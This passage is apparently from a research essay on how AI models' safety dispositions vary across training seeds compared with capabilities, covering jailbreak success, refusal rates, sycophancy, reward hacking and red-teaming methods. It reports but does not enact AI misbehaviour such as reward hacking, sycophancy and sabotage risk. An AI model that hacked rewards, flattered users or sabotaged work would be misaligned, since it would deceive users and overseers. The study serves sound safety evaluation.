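Most spreads are smaller than chance alone would produce, because runs of the same model tend to get the same questions right. The largest spreads are on the shortest tests, so they may reflect the choice of questions more than differences in skill. These results are good evidence that broad competence is reproducible across seeds at this model size.

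By comparison, average refusal rates in Chang and colleagues' smaller models had a spread of 1.4 to 2.7 points between pretraining runs, depending on how much the judge's errors inflated it. Only the scores on the two shortest tests in the table varied that much.

On MMLU, the spread between seeds depended on the question format. When the models had to pick a letter, they scored about as well as guessing, and the spread was 0.49 points. When they were scored on the probabilities they gave to the answer texts, they did well above guessing, and the spread fell to 0.12 points. The models had some of the knowledge but had not yet learned the letter format. In a longer run with a 13-billion-parameter model, the letter score jumped after about 800 billion tokens.

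Changing the data order as well might not have added much variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Either change alone seems enough to cause most of the variation, although five runs give only rough estimates.

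In other recent studies, overall scores also vary little between runs, while scores on particular skills vary more. In *ReScraper* (2026), five runs of a 400-million-parameter model averaged 0.154 on a combined benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.004. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a three-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% over a set of tasks, but their scores on a grammar test spanned 1.6 points.

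*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on many points of grammar. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020 on the paper's learning score. The average gap was 0.177 for one grammatical marker that the models had only partly learned (75.2% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%).

### How runs diverge during training

An exam registers a difference between two models only when it changes an answer. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared all the probabilities that models assign to the next token. For two models θ and θ′ that have read the same text $s_{<t}$, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

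$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta'})=\sum_{s} p_\theta(s\mid s_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_\theta(s\mid s_{<t})}{p_{\theta'}(s\mid s_{<t})}.$$

The measure is zero if the models assign identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities become more different. The researchers averaged it over 4,662 tokens and over pairs of runs, using five PolyPythias seeds for each model size.

For about the first 16 steps, the models assign nearly equal probability to all tokens, and the divergence between them hardly changes. By step 256 they have become much more alike, because all of them have learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they start using context in different ways and diverge sharply. After that they slowly become more alike again. Their loss falls throughout, so they get better at predicting text even while they are diverging.

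Model size matters most in the last phase of training. Runs of the larger models converge with each other faster, whereas runs of the smallest finish about as far apart as they began. The runs agree well on common words and on function words such as "the", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They end up further apart on rare tokens than they were before training.

This fits the idea that abilities vary less between seeds when training exercises them often, and it suggests that results from small models overstate how much seeds matter in larger ones. The same might be true of dispositions, but the evidence is weak. In the study by Chang and colleagues, which jailbreaks worked depended on the pretraining run almost as much at one billion parameters as at 150 million.

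### Skills that only some runs learn

Larger models don't always agree more. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit the training questions. One moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the other moves the first auxiliary. The rules give different results for "The dog that can swim will bark", where only the first rule produces the correct question, "Will the dog that can swim bark?"

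On test sentences of this kind, a model that always uses the correct rule scores 100% and one that always uses the other scores 0%. With 80 seeds and three-layer models, scores clustered around 70%, because most models applied neither rule consistently. The extra capacity of six-layer models let each run follow one rule consistently, so most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%.

An average conceals such a split. If a share π of runs learns the skill and scores $\mu_1$, while the rest score $\mu_0$, the average and the standard deviation between runs are

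$$\bar\mu=\pi\mu_1+(1-\pi)\mu_0, \qquad \sigma=(\mu_1-\mu_0)\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

An average of 50% could mean that every run scores 50%, or that half score 100% and half score 0%. Similarly, a rising average could mean that more runs are learning the skill, or that the successful runs are getting better at it.

Zhao and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds per model size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. A researcher who trained one model of each size could therefore report either a sudden leap in ability or a smooth improvement, depending on the seeds.

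The second formula gives the widest spread when half the runs succeed. If success means 100% and failure 0%, the standard deviation is 50 points when π is 0.5, but 14 points when π is 0.02 or 0.98. The same skill can therefore appear to vary a lot or very little between seeds, depending on when someone tests it.

A larger share of relevant training data or a larger model can stop seeds from splitting into two groups. Zhao and colleagues' half-billion-weight Qwen copies split this way when MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, but above 20%, all 80 copies scored around or above the guessing rate. A 1.5-billion-weight model did so even at 10%. The researchers also trained language models whose distribution of overall training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak, so a normal loss doesn't guarantee that a run has learned a particular skill.

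### Capabilities and tendencies on the same runs

The fairest comparison measures a capability and a disposition on the same models. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek-reasoning experiment, accuracy was 68.7% with one seed and about 76% with the other two, but the language of reasoning never changed. At first sight, this is the opposite of the expected result, since the capability varied more than the disposition.

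The drop in accuracy, however, came mostly from a change in how the model answered logic questions. Accuracy was an average over mathematics, common sense and logic, and logic fell from 56.2 with the first seed to 35.6 with the second, which accounts for about 6.9 of the 7.5 points lost. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute such swings to models answering "unknown" more often. In one model, a new seed cut the share of true statements labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3% without affecting the other two classes. They regard this as a change in the model's default answer, not in its ability to reason.

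How often the model left out the requested final line varied widely between seeds, but the language it reasoned in was the same for every seed. Before fine-tuning, the model had reasoned in Greek in none of 1,000 cases, and the roughly 60,000 training examples all pushed it toward Greek.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, measured several traits in models from different families, trained with direct preference optimization. This is a form of preference training in which a setting, β, scales the preference term in the loss. For each test item, he calculated the margin between the length-adjusted log-probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, which is positive when the model favours the right one. The sycophancy items test whether the model resists false claims, such as that the earth is flat.

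Pollanen trained Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B with five seeds each at β = 0.006, where Mistral's logic scores varied most between seeds. The variances of the margins were:

| Trait | Mistral | LLaMA | Mistral ÷ LLaMA (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.016 | 0.0006 | 27 |
| Format | 0.015 | 0.00001 | 1,751 |
| Sycophancy | 0.783 | 0.0003 | 2,259 |

In Mistral, sycophancy had 49 times the variance of logic, a significant difference even with five seeds if the margins are normally distributed. In LLaMA, logic had about twice the variance of sycophancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The choice of model mattered more than the kind of trait, since logic in Mistral varied about 50 times as much as sycophancy in LLaMA.

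These figures rest on only three items for logic, four for format and two for sycophancy. The size of the gap also depends on the scale used to measure it. Mistral's sycophancy margin had a much wider range than its logic margin across all the values of β that Pollanen tried. As a share of those ranges, the standard deviations are about 26% for sycophancy and 16% for logic, which are too close to distinguish with five seeds.

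The evidence that Mistral was near a tipping point is also weaker than Pollanen suggests. In his main series, which has one run per setting, the logic margin rose from −0.23 at β = 0.006 to +0.16 at β = 0.008. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, given the variance between seeds, and with twelve such steps in the series, one gap that large could arise by chance. For sycophancy, the main run at β = 0.01 had a margin of +1.25, while a separate set of five runs at that setting averaged −0.75. Some of the apparent effects of β could therefore be due to the seed.

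Other studies don't point in one direction either:

- Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two models with three seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The biases varied slightly more than factual knowledge. Models with the same pretrained base also had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.
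- *DACE* (2026) tested two methods of safety training on a Qwen model with three seeds each. On two sets of disguised harmful prompts, the standard deviations were between 0.13 and 0.75 points. On AlpacaEval 2, which rates answers to ordinary instructions, they were 0.68 and 1.12, so here the capability score varied more. One of the six runs came from an earlier publication and the rest were new, which may have added some variation.
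- Van der Wal and colleagues found that measures of gender bias varied widely between their pretraining runs, although accuracy mostly did not. They blame unreliable tests with too few or badly written items, not real differences in bias.

### Settled traits and traits near a tipping point

Both capabilities and dispositions can be very stable or very unstable:

| | Runs agree closely | Runs differ widely |
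|---|---|---|
| Capability | HellaSwag scores in ten seven-billion-weight models | Forming questions in six-layer models, where runs score near 0% or 100% |
| Disposition | Reasoning in Greek after fine-tuning | Leaving out the requested final line, in 3% to 41% of answers |

In all the stable cases, training had settled the trait one way. Suppose models favour one response over another by an average margin *m*, with a standard deviation *s* between seeds. If the margins follow a normal distribution, the chance that a run favours the other response is Φ(−*m*/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is about one run in 740 when *m* is three times *s*, and nearly one in three when *m* is half of *s*. Changing the seed can therefore shift the margins of two traits by the same amount but change behaviour in only one of them.

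A trait can also look consistent across seeds because training barely changed it. All of Pollanen's LLaMA runs started from the same weights and trained for only 200 steps, so they may agree on logic because none of them changed much. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that another pretraining run would behave the same way. The Greek result is stronger evidence of consistency, since fine-tuning completely changed the behaviour under every seed.

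The explanation is circular if the only evidence that a trait is near a tipping point is that it varies between seeds. It needs a measure that is available before anyone compares seeds. For capabilities, the amount of relevant training data might serve. Fehlauer and colleagues found more agreement on frequent words, and Zhao and colleagues found more consistent success on MMLU as its share of the training data grew. None of the refusal studies described earlier gradually increased the amount of safety data to see whether retrained models came to refuse the same prompts.

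Dispositions could still vary more than capabilities on average. If fewer training examples bear on honesty or refusal than on general competence, dispositions will be near a tipping point more often. In the nine reward-hacking runs that did not collapse, hacking also varied more than competence, though mostly because of one run. The strongest evidence that the kind of trait itself matters comes from Mistral, whose sycophancy varied more than its logic even at the setting where logic was least stable. But sycophancy may also have been near a tipping point at that setting, and two test items are too few to tell.

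## What each answer implies for safety training

Retraining with a new seed may remove a fault that appears in only some runs but will reproduce one that appears in every run, so a developer who finds a fault needs to know which kind it is. Dispositions could vary across seeds more than capabilities do, vary about as much, or be stable but wrong, and each possibility calls for different tests and repairs.

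### One model serves everyone

Chance variation in a model's answers evens out over millions of conversations, but variation between training runs doesn't, because a developer usually trains one model and gives it to everyone.

Suppose *R* separately trained models receive *M* harmful requests in total, split equally between them. If all requests are equally hard and the models comply with a share *p* on average, the variance of the overall share of harmful answers is roughly

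$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{R}+\frac{p(1-p)}{M}.$$

Suppose a model receives a million harmful requests, and compliance averages 15% across training runs, with a spread of 4 percentage points between runs. Chance variation in individual answers typically shifts the number of harmful answers by about 360, while chance variation between training runs shifts it by 40,000. That is 4% of requests, and the percentage doesn't shrink as more people use the model.

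Spreading the users over 100 separately trained models would cut the 40,000 to about 4,000. But it would help attackers who can choose which model to use. A jailbreak that works on one training run in five will almost certainly work on at least one of the 100 models.

Relying on one model also has an advantage, because the developer can test the exact weights it will release, and seed variance doesn't weaken those tests. Seed variance does weaken inferences from that model to another run. Developers make such inferences when they reuse evidence from an earlier model or claim that a training method works in general.

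### If dispositions vary more than capabilities

If dispositions vary more than capabilities do, a retrained model needs its own safety tests even if its capability scores haven't changed. Chang and colleagues conclude that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find failures. An old list of jailbreaks is still a good place to start, because the prompts that worked best on one of their models worked nearly as often on another run. Passing that list is weaker evidence of safety, since the list doesn't cover weaknesses that only the new run has. Rankings of attacks carry over even less well. When one jailbreak template beat another by 10 to 20 points, the order reversed on another pretraining run a quarter of the time.

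The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI can relax requirements for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than another. Developers may not have to publish summaries of their safety documents for such a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A copy of a Wikipedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that these models can be exempt from external evaluation, and that the judgement of whether a model qualifies rests partly on comparable benchmark performance. If dispositions vary more than capabilities, comparable benchmark scores are poor evidence of similar safety. Even models with comparable refusal rates can have different weaknesses.

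Developers would also have to compare safety methods over several seeds. Suppose one method truly beats another by 4 points and runs of each method have a standard deviation of 4 points. Detecting the difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 17 runs of each method. With three runs of each, the difference would be detected only about one time in six. If the standard deviation is 2 points, six runs of each are enough.

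Safety training studies differ in how many seeds they use. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, fixes one seed and reports the final model. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) trains with three seeds and reports their average. A single run can still be convincing if the effect is large. In the first study, safety training cut the success rate of one set of multilingual attacks on an open model from 15.4% to 0.8%, far more than the spread of 2 or 3 points that Chang and colleagues found between runs. An improvement of 2 points from one run would be weak evidence, since it is within that spread.

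High variance also has a benefit, because a fault that appears in only some runs may disappear if the developer repeats the training stage that caused it. A new post-training seed hardly changed which prompts Chang and colleagues' models failed on, so removing a particular weakness might require pretraining again, which could introduce others.

### If both vary alike

If dispositions and capabilities vary by similar amounts across seeds, developers can use the same methods to test both. They would repeat safety tests as often as capability tests and include the variation between runs in the error bars.

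These methods suffice only if developers use them. A good example is *Tulu 3* (2024), the open post-training recipe on which Chang and colleagues based theirs. *Tulu 3* ran supervised fine-tuning with several seeds on models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, found noticeable differences in average performance and stressed the importance of multiple training runs. Many studies of capabilities report only one run, and copying them would not be enough if both traits varied widely.

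Even if capabilities and refusal rates vary equally across seeds, a developer might reasonably require a more precise test for refusals, because the same difference can have worse consequences there. A run that scores two points lower on an exam is slightly less useful, whereas a run that refuses harmful requests two percentage points less often gives 20 more harmful answers per thousand such requests.

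### If dispositions are stable but wrong

When every run has the same fault, retraining with a new seed reproduces it. Fixing it requires changing the data or the objective, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in a few of the CoinRun training levels.

A developer might instead keep retraining until a model passes the safety test. Suppose a share *q* of runs has a fault, the test catches it 90% of the time and sound models always pass. The chance that the first model to pass has the fault is

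$$\frac{0.1\,q}{0.1\,q+(1-q)}.$$

If 20% of runs have the fault, a model that passes the test has a 2.4% chance of having it. If 95% of runs have it, the chance is 66%, so a developer who retrains until a model passes will probably end up with a faulty one that the test missed. Retraining this way is therefore reasonable when the fault is rare but dangerous when it is common.

A fault that appears at one stage of training may need to be fixed at an earlier stage. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the gap in refusals came from the last slice of pretraining data, so rerunning post-training with new seeds wouldn't have closed it. The model that kept more refusals lost a little capability during pretraining and almost no more during preference training.

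A fault can also be partly shared across seeds and partly random, like the harmfulness that Fraser and colleagues measured after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data. Choosing another seed might have improved the score by a few points, but even the best seed's model was much worse than the original, and replacing the answers in the training data helped far more.

### Telling the cases apart

To find out which case applies, a developer can train several models with different random seeds, give them all the same capability and disposition tests, and sample many answers to each prompt.

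| What the runs show, after removing measurement noise | Likely case | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Similar exam scores, but different refusal rates or different failed prompts | Dispositions vary more | Test every run separately and compare methods over several seeds |
| Similar spreads on both tests | Both vary alike | Use the same number of runs and the same kind of error bars for both |
| Close agreement on behaviour that the developer didn't intend | Stable but wrong | Change the data or the objective |

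For a single fault, the developer can count how many new runs have it. The original run doesn't count, because finding the fault there prompted the question. If all four new runs show the fault, we can be 95% confident that it occurs in at least 47% of runs. If none do, we can be 95% confident that it occurs in at most 53%. Four runs can therefore distinguish a nearly universal fault from a rare one, but they can't give a precise rate.

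A fault that appears under every post-training seed may still come from a chance feature of the one base model that all those runs share. Before attributing the fault to the data, the developer should test a model from another pretraining run on the same data, perhaps a smaller one.

OpenAI's study of documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems shows why repeated runs matter. On every chat test, both models trained on such documents did at least as well as the baseline model, which was trained on neither kind. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more prominent to the models, whether they described good or bad behaviour. But the baseline might have scored badly by chance. A second run of each version would help distinguish these explanations.

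The test can also mislead. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on school mathematics. The fine-tuned model scored as less harmful than the original on one safety benchmark and more harmful on another. A developer using only one of these benchmarks could look for a fault in the wrong place. Sampling too few answers also causes errors. *The Instability of Safety* estimates that using a single answer per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, so an apparent fault may disappear when the tester asks the same model again.

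### How few runs miss a rare fault

If a fault occurs in a share *q* of runs and the test always detects it, the chance that testing *n* independent runs fails to reveal it is $(1-q)^n$.

| Share of runs with the fault | Chance that three runs all miss it | Runs needed to bring that chance below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 14 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.97 | 299 |

A study with three seeds, a common choice in safety research, would therefore have slightly more than a 50% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one run out of five. If the test detects the fault only 80% of the time, the number of runs needed rises from 14 to 18.

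Dubiński and colleagues' technique for keeping a harmful persona from appearing failed on the standard test in one of ten runs. If that is the true failure rate, a study with three seeds would have had a 73% chance of missing the failure and might have reported that the technique was reliable.

These numbers matter most to people who recommend a method for others to use. A developer releasing a single model can test that model directly for faults, no matter how rarely other runs would produce them.

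### Choosing the best of five runs

A developer who has trained several runs can get a safer model by releasing the one that scores safest, but that score will exaggerate how safe the model is.

Suppose refusal rates have a true standard deviation of 4 points between runs, and the test adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. Observed scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5$. The highest of five normally distributed scores lies on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to be 1.163 × 5 ≈ 5.8 points better than average. Only 16/25 of the variance in the scores comes from real differences, so the expected true advantage is

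$$1.163\times 5\times\frac{16}{25}\approx 3.7 \text{ points}.$$

The developer gains 3.7 points of refusal, but would overstate the gain by 2.1 points if it published the winning score. Testing the winner again on new prompts removes this bias. A longer test also improves the choice. With four times as many prompts, the noise would fall to 1.5 points, the true gain would rise to 4.4 points, and the measured gain would be 5.0 points.

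The gain applies only to what the developer selects for. If exam scores and refusal rates are unrelated across runs, the run with the best exam score will refuse no more often than average. Selecting for refusal alone may favor a run that refuses more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

### When lucky seeds stay lucky

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested whether a run that does well on one set of inputs also does well on another. They trained small image classifiers with ten seeds on each of two tasks, recognising handwritten digits and detecting frost in pictures of Mars. For each of 100 test images, they then used a program to try to prove that no pixel change smaller than a limit ε could alter the classifier's label. A model's certified robustness is the share of images with such a proof.

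| Task | Spread in accuracy (points) | Largest spread in certified robustness (points) | Correlation between two halves of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.057 | 28.9 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Frost on Mars | 0.198 | 11.8 | 0.31 to 0.83 |

The correlation between two tests of the same runs shows how much of the best run's lead is real. In the invented refusal example, two tests of equal length would have a correlation of 16/25, or 0.64. A digit classifier that looked unusually robust on the first 50 images almost always was on the other 50 too. But for the frost classifiers at the worst value of ε, a run that scored one standard deviation above average on the first half would score only about 0.3 standard deviations above average on the second.

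The low correlation of 0.31 is uncertain, since with ten runs its 95% interval is about −0.4 to 0.8. Le and Cao doubt that adding test images would reduce the spread much, and they are probably right about the digits. But for the frost pictures, chance in the choice of 100 images could produce a spread of 4 to 5 points, and the observed spread was only 4.9 to 6.3 at five of the six values of ε.

The contrast with accuracy is also less extreme than it looks. Le and Cao stopped training each model when it reached a fixed test accuracy, which kept the spread in accuracy small, and accuracy on the digits was close to its ceiling. Robustness varied about 500 times as much as accuracy in percentage points, but only about 11 times as much in log-odds. The proving program had five minutes per image, so some of the remaining spread in robustness may reflect how easy each network is to analyse.

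Le and Cao's study shows that a safety property, certified robustness, can vary widely between models of nearly equal accuracy. Their training procedure rewarded correct labels but didn't directly reward certified robustness, so the result fits the idea that seeds matter most for traits that training doesn't determine. Certified robustness is not a disposition as defined here, though, because each image has a right label.

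Le and Cao compared their spreads between seeds with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, smaller than the largest spread on either task. Those papers used methods designed to increase robustness, which may also make it vary less between seeds. The comparison is therefore a reason to repeat their experiments, but it doesn't refute their results.

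Le and Cao also object to choosing the most robust seed, because this treats the seed as a setting to tune. The objection is sound when someone claims that a method works, but weaker when a developer only wants to use the selected model and tests it again on new data.

### What the remedies cost

Adding seeds takes much more compute in pretraining than in fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues note that each of Madaan and colleagues' ten seven-billion-parameter pretraining runs took about 15,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s. Fourteen such runs would take about 210,000. Fine-tuning runs still multiply quickly when a study varies several settings. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) combined four models, two adapter sizes, two judges, five training sequences and two strengths of preference training. With three seeds, that makes 480 combinations, and each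 additional seed would add 160.

Early stopping needs only one training run but many tests. Schreiber and Goldstein report that stopping before misalignment appeared preserved 93% of the task learning on average, but the last safe step could differ between seeds, so the developer has to find it for each run. Because "safe" here means only that the misalignment wasn't statistically significant, a shorter test could make a later, more misaligned version look safe.

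Another remedy is to average the weights of several runs into a single model, which costs no more to use than any one of them. The results are mixed:

- *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) fine-tuned a decision-making model with four seeds. Two seeds disagreed on 9.5% of decisions, while the average of two differed from each of them on 5.2%. Averaging produced a compromise between the runs but no measurable gain in accuracy.
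- *Project Greenhouse* (2026) averaged four runs of a model that ranks search results. The average scored slightly higher than the typical run, by an amount close to the variation between runs.
- In *Tulu 3*, the best weight average was about as good as the best single run, so the developers released the single run.
- *Temporal Self-Distillation* (2026) averaged five seeds of a video model and got a score of 34.65. The best single run scored 36.48, and even the model before fine-tuning did better than the average.

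These are all capability results, so they don't show whether averaging makes refusals more consistent. *AlignMerge* (2025) cites work in which merging individually safe models produced a highly misaligned one, although those models were not seeds of the same model.

Averaging weights also can't reduce the variation between pretraining runs, which matters most for jailbreaks. *Pre-training under infinite compute* averaged the weights of separate pretraining runs and got nearly random performance, probably because the runs ended in different basins of the loss landscape.

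Averaging the scores of several reward models avoids this problem because it leaves their weights separate. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it reduces reward hacking but can't remove errors that all the reward models share. The developer also has to train and run every model.

Testing every release takes far less compute than pretraining. Chang and colleagues' jailbreak test needs about 64,000 answers per model, or at most 33 million tokens, while pretraining each of their one-billion-parameter models took 100 billion tokens. The test should cover the final version, since safety can change between training stages. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured unsafe answers at each stage of OLMo 3, an open model. On one benchmark, the rate for its instruction-following version fell from 39.0% to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose after preference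 training and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. These changes are effects of training stages, not seeds, but a developer who tested only after fine-tuning would have missed the later ones.

### What developers disclose

Keyword searches of 2026 system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models) and safety frameworks found no safety results from repeated training runs. The searches returned system cards only from Anthropic, so other companies may have published such results. They also returned OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, but found no mention of repeated runs in it.

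In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic bases its expectations about sabotage partly on experience with earlier models. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Using evidence from earlier models is reasonable, but how much it reveals about a new model depends partly on how much dispositions vary between training runs.

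Differences between released versions can't settle whether dispositions vary across seeds more than capabilities do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than that of previous Sonnet models. A new version can differ in data, methods and size as well as in the seed, so nobody can attribute the increase to the seed.

According to The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*, an OpenAI developer who posts as Roon informally claimed that a model's personality can shift with every training run even when the dataset stays the same. Roon gave no measurements and did not compare personality with capability.

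Developers could produce better evidence without training new models. A team that fine-tunes with several seeds and releases the best run, as the *Tulu 3* team did, already has the rejected models. Running the same refusal, honesty and capability tests on the rejected and released models would show how much each trait varies between post-training seeds. This would require little more than generating and grading the answers.
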